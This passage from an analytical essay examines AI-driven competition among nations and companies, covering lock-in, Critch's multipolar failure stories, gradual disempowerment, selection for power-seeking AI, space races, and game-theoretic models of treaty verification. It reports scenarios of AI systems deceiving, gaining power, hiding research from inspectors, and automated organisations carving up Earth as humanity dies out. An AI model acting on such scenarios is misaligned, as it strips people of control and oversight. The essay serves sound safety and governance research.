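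The result also depends on what happens to the loser. In the table, sharing becomes more attractive as the total grows because the loser of a fight gets none of the growth. If the loser instead kept a twentieth of the total in both cases, it would have 0.1 in the first and 100 in the second, and the advantage of sharing would be 0.8 in both, even with logarithmic value. The table's assumption is a fair description of a war that ruins a country, but less so of one that leaves the loser somewhat poorer in a very rich world.

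Under logarithmic value, taking 90% of the total instead of half is worth an extra 0.59 whether there are 2 units or 2,000. Drexler recognises this problem but argues that real people don't value wealth this way, since most would be far more excited about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about choosing between $100 million and $200 million. That seems right for personal spending, but it depends on people facing a single choice while they are still poor by future standards. If growth arrives gradually, rivals will have got used to being rich by the time they face later choices, and another doubling may seem as attractive as the last.

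History gives some reason to doubt that having enough for all would end a race. Western Europeans were about three times as rich per person in 1913 as in 1820, and they went to war the next year. Drexler could reply that a thousandfold increase is much larger, and that leaders in 1914 weren't deciding how to share such a gain.

Some people's goals don't have diminishing returns. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible in the universe may value a second thousand units of resources as much as the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* leans towards the view that even an abundant future could fall far short of the best one. It spells out the uncomfortable implication that a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction could be better than a guaranteed future that most people would find wonderful. A leader who believed this might refuse to share resources.

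Differences in what people want can also make sharing easier. The forum post *Stratified Utopia* suggests that ordinary human wishes mostly concern resources close to home, while people with more unusual and ambitious goals care mainly about the far larger resources beyond. The first group could then have the Earth and the second distant space. The post acknowledges that this division wouldn't satisfy some values, such as those of someone who can't accept any suffering on Earth.

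### Goods that growth can't multiply

Economists call a good positional when its value depends on having more of it than others do. Growth can't give everyone the largest house on the street, even if it gives everyone a larger house. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument. He hopes vast wealth will soften the problem, because even people far below the richest could live very well. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem.

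Security is often positional too. If two rivals each have a thousand missiles and each builds a thousand times more, neither is safer. A government that owned 1% of an immensely rich world could give its people comfortable lives and still be unable to defend them. Drexler says strong defences could make unequal countries safe from each other, though he leaves the details for elsewhere. If he is wrong, a country that expects to be rich but defenceless may prefer to keep racing, because stopping would mean trusting its rival to let it stay rich.

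Growth can't duplicate a disputed island or holy city either, and it may make other territory more valuable. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country able to collect the rest would have far more to gain from claiming it first. Davidson points out that even if countries claimed resources in space in proportion to the size of their economies, a country that was briefly far ahead could make its lead permanent. Even if each side would be content with half, both might rush to make their claims for fear that the other would take everything.

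## How could AI make a competition permanent?

Rivals who have failed to reach a deal sometimes stop competing because something else changes. AI could make each of the following endings less likely. Three ageing Soviet leaders died in under two and a half years, and their successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Iran and Iraq fought for eight years and accepted a ceasefire in 1988, when both were exhausted. In October 1918 German sailors refused to sail for a last battle with the British fleet, and within two weeks Germany had lost its emperor and signed an armistice. Navies stopped ordering battleships once aircraft could sink them.

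### Endings that AI could take away

In *AGI and Lock-in*, written for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman review what has brought governments down and argue that AI could remove most of these causes. Much of their argument also applies to races between governments, because such a race lasts only as long as those governments want it to.

An AI system doesn't age, and if it has copies in many places, it can survive an accident or assassination. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s. Stalin could then have ruled indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

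The evidence on how much a leader's death matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his co-authors cite, suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. The figure is probably that small because many dictators lose power to coups and revolts before they die of old age. If AI prevented coups and revolts too, death would be one of the few ways left for a dictator to lose power, so preventing it would matter much more.

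Children often drop their parents' quarrels. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. People might also alter their own minds, for instance to make their loyalty to a party or religion unshakeable. A hatred between two countries could then pass unchanged from one generation to the next.

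The German mutiny worked because the admirals needed sailors to run their ships. A government with AI soldiers and police wouldn't depend on anyone who might refuse an order, and it could afford to watch everyone who might rebel. Finnveden and his co-authors note that in 2022, computing power that probably matched a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall much further.

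AI could also keep rivals from becoming exhausted. People tire of a war when it kills their relatives and causes shortages. A country that could double its robots and factories every year could lose half of them every year and still be as strong as when it began.

New technology is harder to rule out, because it can keep upsetting the balance between rivals until nothing important is left to invent, a point known as technological maturity. AI would speed up invention, so rivals might face such upheavals more often before then.

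AI would have to remove nearly all of these endings to lock a race in. Suppose that each year a race has a 1% chance of ending through a change of leaders, 0.5% through exhaustion, 0.3% through revolt and 0.2% through new technology. The total chance is then about 2% a year, and half of such races end within about 35 years. If leaders never changed, it would take about 70 years for half to end. If only new technology could still end a race, it would take about 350.

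The same stability would also protect a peace. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one eventually. The odds of each outcome then depend on how easy each stable state is to reach. If a race has a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent peace and a 0.5% chance of becoming a permanent competition, two-thirds of such races will end in peace.

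### Handing the competition to machines

A competition could outlast people's wish to compete if they had handed it over to AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 forum post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this might happen in a multipolar world, meaning one with several powers and no singleton. His main story goes roughly like this:

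1. Companies buy software that manages staff better than human managers do. Companies without it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, because they make deals faster than people can.
3. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm.
4. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones, and relax their rules.
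5. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch retells the story with software that replaces engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them, so it can be easier to redirect the whole group than one member. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI would only send its customers to another company.

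*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, like the rulers Carvalho describes, has served people fairly well because it depended on them. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies therefore have to please people, whose money comes mostly from work. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies instead of workers.

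Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Either would become harder to reverse, because people would stop training for jobs that AI might soon take. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe how human expertise could erode in radiology. Junior doctors would learn from the AI's annotations, and senior ones would lose the habit of reading scans unaided, so both would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

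Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned Critch's story in an online discussion. He asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders would let them run out of food and air. It could put as much effort into securing those as into building factories, and it could warn the board of the danger. Critch answered that the boards would have told their AI systems to stop consulting them, because consultation was slow and rivals had given it up. Every board would want all of them to slow down, but none would want to do so alone.

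Without consultation, small errors would add up. An AI that acts as its owners would wish 99.99% of the time still makes a hundred bad choices in every million. But Christiano's objection implies that people lose out in this story only if alignment is imperfect, or if most of them own no part of the companies and have only their labour to sell. People who owned shares in well-aligned companies could keep receiving income from a competition they no longer understood.

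Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. The feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse, but people who see a danger coming organise against it. They may even act on a mistaken belief, as when depositors empty a sound bank because of a rumour. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

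This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, and expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance would also be strongest early, while employers still needed workers who could strike, and it would have to succeed in every leading country.

### What competition favours

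Competition could also displace people through selection pressure, in which whatever survives competition best becomes common. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems. He expects competition between companies and between armies to produce AI that takes over human roles, deceives others and gains power.

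*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls AI behaviour selfish if it reduces human control, whether or not the AI intends harm. An AI that helped people build systems that were more intelligent but harder to understand would be selfish in this sense, though its developers might be pleased with it.

Bostrom described an extreme case of this in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). Much of what makes life worth living, such as play, art and friendship, may do little to help an agent multiply. Agents that gave these up could outnumber those that didn't, and so could agents that replaced parts of their minds with more efficient modules until nothing conscious remained. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

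The gentler agents fall further behind the more growth they give up. Suppose two groups start at the same size. One reinvests everything, and the other gives up a fixed share *s* of its growth rate to pursue things it values. By the time the first group has grown *G*-fold, it is *G*^*s* times larger than the second.

| Share of growth given up | Lead after 1,000-fold growth | Lead after billionfold growth |
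|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 1% | 1.07 times | 1.23 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 32 times | about 32,000 times |

If all groups grow faster, the leader pulls ahead sooner, but its lead is no larger by the time it has grown a given amount. If two groups start out equal and one gives up 1% of its growth rate, it will still have about 45% of everything when the other has grown a billionfold, whereas if it gives up half, it will have almost nothing. Selection for the fastest growers is therefore a serious danger if human oversight greatly slows a company down, but a much smaller one if people only want a modest share of the proceeds.

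Selection doesn't always favour ruthlessness. People bred dogs to be tame, and customers will pay for AI that does as they ask. Hendrycks suggests that developers could design AI systems' motives carefully and limit what the systems can do, and that institutions could encourage cooperation. But companies would have less reason to care what people want if they mostly sold to other automated companies, as in Critch's story.

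### Rivals who scatter through space

Governments on Earth could still try to agree on limits to such competition, but distance might make agreement impossible in space. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore give space settlement in many directions as an example of lock-in.

MacAskill estimates that the sun emits enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. He thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate research.

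Such craft would be very hard to recall. If one travels at 99% of the speed of light and its owners send a recall message a year after launch, the message takes 99 years to catch up. Two settlements a thousand light-years apart would need two thousand years to exchange an offer and an answer. Each would learn of the other's breach of an agreement a thousand years late, and any punishment would take at least another thousand years to arrive.

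The economist Robin Hanson described how a race to settle space might unfold in "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998). The settlers at the frontier would always be the descendants of those who had travelled fastest, so selection would favour groups that used up whatever they reached to launch the next wave, perhaps taking whole solar systems apart for a slight gain in speed. All the groups might prefer to travel more slowly and waste less, but any group that slowed down would find the next stars already taken.

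This race would eventually end. Because the universe is expanding, settlers can only reach galaxies within a limited distance. Once they had claimed those, there would be nothing left to race for. But the waste would be irreversible, and neighbours might remain hostile.

Distance alone needn't make separate space expeditions enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that the expeditions could all carry the same stable values and a procedure for settling any differences if they met again. But the groups sending them would have to agree on the values and the procedure before the first launch, and any group able to launch alone could leave before there was an agreement.

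### Defences that no one can break

Strong defences usually make races less dangerous, as Jervis argued, but they also protect bad governments. Hitler claimed his Reich would last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve because other countries could invade it.

In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way to overcome them. MacAskill points out that if defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no further invention would take it away, and each power could keep whatever it held. He thinks star systems might be defensible in this way. If so, whoever claimed them first, or the richest bidders if they were auctioned, could keep them indefinitely.

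Two powers that can't conquer each other have little reason to keep adding weapons, so an arms race need not result. Coordination failures would last longer, because nobody could force anyone to end them. Suppose a hundred powers would all be safer if none of them ran a certain dangerous experiment, but one refuses to stop. The others couldn't invade it, and if it made everything it needed, it wouldn't fear trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol either.

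Ideas can spread to a rival country even when armies can't invade it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Hostility could therefore last forever only if such examples didn't sway rulers. They might not sway their subjects either, since MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced AI could design a population that sincerely supported the regime.

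### Can gentler values keep up?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has separately answered the argument from selection. He imagines two civilisations that begin to settle the universe at about the same time. One wants to create happy lives, and the other, which he calls the Locusts, only wants to spread. The first can spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts if it waits to create happy lives until its probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can. The probes only need to carry some extra data telling them what to do at the end. Shulman estimates that this might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

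For this to work, the civilisation must be patient, because using resources early would slow its expansion. Its probes must also have the right goals and keep them. Shulman expects computers to preserve instructions far better than living things preserve their genes, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. But giving the probes the right goals would first require solving alignment. Space must also be limited, because with endless resources even a tiny speed advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround the civilisation. If the civilisation stopped to enjoy what it had gained, it would also have to be able to defend it.

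People can't be completely patient, because they have to eat during the race. In the long run, feeding them would take a tiny share of the available resources, since the energy in the food that eight billion people eat is less than a hundred-trillionth of the sun's output. But farming takes up more than a third of the Earth's land, which AI companies might want for other things. Critch agrees that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but worries that ruthless competitors would win before then.

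Shulman's reply is therefore convincing about selection in space but weaker about the first years after AGI, when people could still lose control of the economy. Much of the waste Hanson describes would also remain, because the patient civilisation would at first burn resources for speed, like the Locusts. Shulman expects it to stop well before the end, once extra speed would gain it little. Even if it wasted nothing, the patient civilisation would have to share the universe with the Locusts.

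### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano worries that competition affects people's values as well as who wins. Rivals under pressure adopt whatever beliefs help them fight, and hand decisions to whatever AI is available first. He proposes separating competition from reflection by having AI systems earn money, fight if necessary and keep people safe while people take as long as they like to decide what they want. People would then tell the AI how to use the resources it had gained.

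If this worked, a group's values would no longer affect its chances of winning, so selection would have much less influence on which values survived. But it requires AI that is well aligned, can shield people from the competition, and competes equally well whatever its owners value. If the only AI strong enough to compete had goals of its own, people could stay in the race only by giving up control.

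Rivals could still influence each other's reflection. If Alice and Bob discuss their values while their AI systems compete, each has a reason to mislead the other, and AI could make both better at it. They could reflect separately, but might then struggle to trust each other when they met again. Christiano doubts that this problem has a clean solution.

Alice and Bob might also learn who had won before agreeing how to treat the loser. Christiano tentatively suggests that they could promise early on to divide everything as they would have agreed to without knowing the result. AI would predict what that agreement would have been. Such a promise faces the same commitment problem as an early agreement on a singleton.

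He also admits that competition weeds out some foolish beliefs and careless decisions, which a group with guaranteed wealth might never have to correct.

The proposal protects people's values, but the competition would continue, with its waste and danger of war. If people decided after a century of reflection that they wanted to stop, their AI systems might already have spread too far to recall, or a hostile power might have built defences that nobody could break.

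### Would capable rivals call a truce?

If permanent competition is so wasteful, capable AI systems should be able to see this and agree to stop. A commenter on Critch's post argued that an AI that served its owner well could modify itself to cooperate with similar rivals, and would have a reason to do so even if it thought few rivals would do the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both sides get 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing. Suppose an AI restrains itself only when it recognises a rival that will do the same. Compared with always racing, it gains 2 when it meets such a rival and, if it makes no mistakes, loses nothing against other rivals. Even if only one rival in a hundred is like this, switching from racing is worthwhile if the AI wrongly trusts fewer than about 2% of the racers it meets. So the argument is strong if verification is very good.

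Trivedi and colleagues doubt that greater ability would by itself bring cooperation. They imagine competing AI booking systems in San Francisco that make reservations their users may not need. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job perfectly, but hundreds of people can't get a table while fully booked restaurants have empty ones. They argue that more capable systems may speed up this kind of escalation, and that a bad equilibrium can be hard or impossible to escape. But their criticism applies to AI that developers train as if the world would never react to it. AI trained among rivals that adapt might do better.

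A truce also requires an outcome that both sides prefer to racing. Shulman's Locusts might accept a truce that let them spread with less waste, but a power that cared only about destroying its enemy would not. If that power had unbreakable defences, its rivals couldn't force it to stop either.

Machines could also agree on a truce that left people out. In one of Critch's stories, three automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each expands and fortifies its own sector as quickly as it can, and humanity dies out. To prevent this, people would have to secure a place in any truce while the machines still needed them.

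## Does AI speed up a race more than it helps to stop it?

Better AI could help rivals catch each other cheating, but could also make cheating more tempting. One way to compare these effects is to ask how long a breach can stay hidden before an agreement stops being worth keeping.

### How quickly must rivals catch a cheat?

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, and a lone racer gets 5. Suppose A and B play it every month. Both show restraint until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race forever. A side that cheats gets 5 a month until the other finds out, and 1 a month afterwards.

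Future payoffs count for less than present ones, partly because people are impatient and partly because the game might end, for instance if someone builds AGI. With a discount factor of 0.9, each month's payoff counts for 90% as much as the previous month's. If the detection lag is six months, the months after detection carry 0.9^6, or 53%, of the total weight. Cheating is then worth 2.87 a month on average, slightly less than the 3 from restraint. With a lag of seven months it is worth 3.09, so each side would cheat.

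In general, restraint holds if

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ is the discount factor, L is the detection lag, T is the temptation (what a lone racer gets), R is the reward for mutual restraint and P is the payoff when both race. With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

Now suppose AI raises the temptation to 9 and lowers the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to −4. The right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to two. (The −4 doesn't appear in the condition, because the victim of the cheating suffers it. But if the victim still got 0, the two sides could do better than mutual restraint by taking turns to race alone.)

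| Change | T | R | P | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 periods |
| AI raises the temptation | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 periods |
| AI also makes restraint more rewarding | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 periods |
| AI instead makes mutual racing more harmful | 9 | 3 | −3 | 6 periods |

Higher stakes make an agreement more fragile when the gain from cheating grows faster than the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing. But if AI doubled every payoff, the tolerable lag would stay the same. The Montreal Protocol survived years of hidden CFC-11 production, partly because a little extra CFC-11 gave no country much of an advantage over the others.

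AI may also shorten the periods. Suppose it doubles the pace of research. If the discounting comes from the chance that someone will build AGI, a period shrinks from a month to half a month. Two periods then last one month, whereas six periods used to last six months. Detection would have to become six times faster just to leave the agreement as secure as before. The change is smaller if much of the discounting is ordinary impatience, which doesn't depend on how fast research moves.

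Random audits can serve the same purpose as a fixed lag. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) sketches a proof of the condition above for a lag of one period, and assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80% of the time. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, inspectors need to audit each side about once every seven periods. If the temptation payoff rises to 9, they need to audit three times as often.

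### What if AGI could arrive at any moment?

Abraham and colleagues extend their model of two countries by adding a fixed chance in every round that one country builds AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both earn ordinary returns from AI. The countries also race forever after a breach, which the other side discovers one round later.

The model also works with longer lags. The table below uses the made-up values from the first section. AGI is worth 12 to the winner and 2 to the loser, hurrying lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, and a country that takes its time while its rival hurries has a 20% chance of coming first. In each round before AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma.

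| Chance of AGI in each round | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13 rounds |
| 10% | 6 rounds |
| 20% | 2 rounds |
| 30% | 1 round |
| 45% | none |

A government that comes to believe AGI is close therefore has more reason to cheat, even if nothing else about the agreement changes. The model is somewhat too pessimistic, because in it the chance of AGI is the same whether or not the countries hurry. A real agreement would aim to delay AGI, so both sides would benefit from restraint for longer.

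The worst case is that one party cheats and wins before anyone notices. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable around the time of superintelligence, because "breakout" would be too easy and anyone who fell months behind might never catch up. If he is right, a threat to race after discovering a breach would be empty, because the race would already be over.

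Negotiators can try to prevent this by setting limits well short of the danger. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. An AI agreement could similarly stop development at a point where a cheat would still need two years to reach superintelligence. But physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence needs, and research keeps reducing the amount required for any given ability.

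### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reports a result that seems to contradict the pattern so far, in which more information has always helped. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

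A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds instead, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is worth 0 to the team, the same as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 2. In that range, a team's capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

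| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because a team with no idea whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

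In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, so the right-hand column is more accurate.

The highest score always wins in that model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number for how decisive a small lead is. At 0 the winner is random, and at very high values the better performer always wins. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, public information becomes the riskier of the two at a value of 6. At that level, a state that gave up half of its precautions would beat an equally capable and fully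 careful rival about 95% of the time. In less decisive races, public information lowers the risk because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up, and by 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup, but the news of Sputnik intensified competition. The United States had let its own satellite project drift, and sped it up after the Soviet launch proved that the rivals were close.

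South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases can't test it. Secrecy can also start a race. Albert Einstein later said of the American bomb project that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

A large gap between the leader and the laggard doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the same research as showing that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high.

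These results are compatible with the case for inspections, because they concern a different kind of information. In the models, knowing how capable a rival is increases the danger, while an agreement needs evidence of whether the rival is keeping its promises. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have made no promises and can't punish each other for being careless. An AI inspector that reported only whether each side was complying could provide the useful information without much of the harmful kind. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

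The two kinds are hard to separate completely. If both sides accept the same limit on training, each can roughly guess what the other's AI can do. An inspector who reports a breach also reveals that the rival may be about to take the lead, just when that news is most likely to cause panic.

### How people behave when they fall behind

Calculations like these assume that people weigh risks sensibly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this by having 338 people play, in pairs, the game described in the first section. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The maximum risk of a setback from unsafe choices was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

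The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

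These patterns emerged only after the main predictions had failed, so they need testing in a new experiment. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that rivals will slow down just because a race becomes more dangerous. In the formula for the detection lag, a worse outcome from mutual racing makes restraint more stable, but only if the players respond to it.

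### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives goes up. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm goes from expecting to gain from achieving AGI to expecting to lose from it, but still races.

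Suppose there are ten equal firms, that safe AGI is worth 30 to whichever builds it, and that a disaster costs every firm 100. If the chance of disaster is 25%, a firm building AGI alone has an expected payoff of 22.5 minus 25, or −2.5. But a firm that quits while the other nine continue still faces the 25% chance of disaster, so its expected payoff is −25. Staying gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff to −22.75, so it stays. With these numbers, if all ten stopped together, none would want to start again alone, so the firms are in a stag hunt. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026).

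This explains how the head of an AI company could sincerely call for regulation while investing billions to go faster. In the model, one way to slow the race is for a firm to commit convincingly to moving slowly, because its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider mergers and a cautious public project. Mergers would reduce the pressure to cut corners but would bring the industry closer to a single winner.

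Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that such a race can stop only if developers bear the losses from any disaster they cause. In the example of the ten firms, a firm would quit if it stood to lose more than 90 for causing a disaster, on top of the 100 that every firm loses. But nobody could collect a fine after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Governments would have to make developers pay earlier, for example by penalising near misses or requiring expensive insurance.

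In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. AI that can do research is such a resource, because it is in effect a large number of extra staff. If many companies had it, the model implies that they would mostly use it to go faster.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

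Some of this is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the amount of code rather than its value.

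Producing eight times as much code speeds up AI progress by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time needed to develop a new model, and the rest goes on running experiments, waiting for chips and deciding what to try. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, development takes 65% as long, which makes it about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times faster. Progress could speed up much more if AI also chose which experiments to run.

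Many people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then develops still better AI. Anthropic uses the term for a system that could design and build its successor without human help, and says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Others use the term more loosely, and two researchers writing for METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, say differing definitions have caused a lot of confusion.

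Whether such a process would keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster.

- If each generation needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, development times shrink to 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. Progress keeps accelerating until it meets some physical limit.
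- If each needs 1.5 times as much work, every generation takes 12 months.
- If each needs 1.8 times as much work, development times grow to 14.4 months, then 17.3, even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will prevent AI self-improvement from becoming a runaway process. AI models will become central to developing new ones, but as companies add more agents and computing power, more of the work will be wasted or repeated. It predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, but that changes in the next few years will still be large enough to destabilise society.

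That is plausible, and the figures on code are consistent with it, because a company could produce eight times as much code while each new improvement became harder to find. But an agreement could fail well before any runaway process began. Even if AI doubled the pace of research and then stopped accelerating it, the time available to catch a cheat could fall by half.

Friction might also help by keeping a small lead from deciding the race. A small lead can be decisive if each advance makes the next one much easier, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find the most danger in highly decisive races. If progress is slow and wasteful no matter how much computing power a company has, a rival a few months behind is still in the race and has less reason to panic.

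### Can detection speed up as much?

AI could also speed up detection, but only some of the delay comes from work that AI can do. Suppose satellites and inspectors need one month to collect evidence of a breach, analysts need three months to interpret it, and governments need two months to decide how to respond. If AI cuts the analysis to three days, the total delay falls from six months to just over three. The agreement would still fail, because in the earlier example a higher temptation and faster research reduced the tolerable lag to one month.

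Shortening the remaining delay would require more sensors, inspectors who live on site, and governments that had already agreed how to respond. Young proposes a consortium of developers who share their models. If a developer broke the rules, an automated system would cut off its access within 72 hours of confirming the breach, without waiting for a political decision. Access to the shared models would also give developers more reason to show restraint. But a developer about to overtake all the others would have little use for their models.

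Automatic punishment is dangerous if the evidence is wrong. If agreements end permanently after the first alarm, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, half will collapse within six years even if nobody cheats. Young's proposal includes warnings for minor breaches and ways for offenders to return. This leniency protects honest members from mistakes, but it gives cheats more time.

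Inspectors would also need AI about as good as the developers' own. If a company used its newest system to hide its research while inspectors relied on one from two years earlier, detection could become slower even as everyone's AI improved.

### Can protective tools come first?

If AI brings both dangers and remedies, people might be able to build the remedies first. In 2002 Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* applies this idea to AI.

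The case for funding AI tools that help stop a race is that AI abilities don't arrive in a fixed order. A general AI model needs suitable training data, careful testing and people willing to use it before it can inspect a data centre or negotiate a treaty. If few people are working on this, a modest amount of money could make such a tool available years sooner. The same money would barely affect the main AI race, which already has hundreds of billions of dollars behind it.

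*Racing to the Precipice* suggests steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Its model gives some idea of how much a protective tool could help. If a new tool halved the speed that a team loses by being fully safe, the chance of disaster for two teams with full enmity and public information would fall from 42% to 23%. But reducing that loss of speed might also attract new competitors. If three more teams joined the race, the chance would rise to 45%, slightly higher than it was for two teams without the tool.

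A more common objection is that the same tools help the racers. An AI that can find forbidden research in a company's code can probably do that research too. For example, in 2017 safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. They wanted to make AI do what people want, but the method later helped companies turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which intensified the race.

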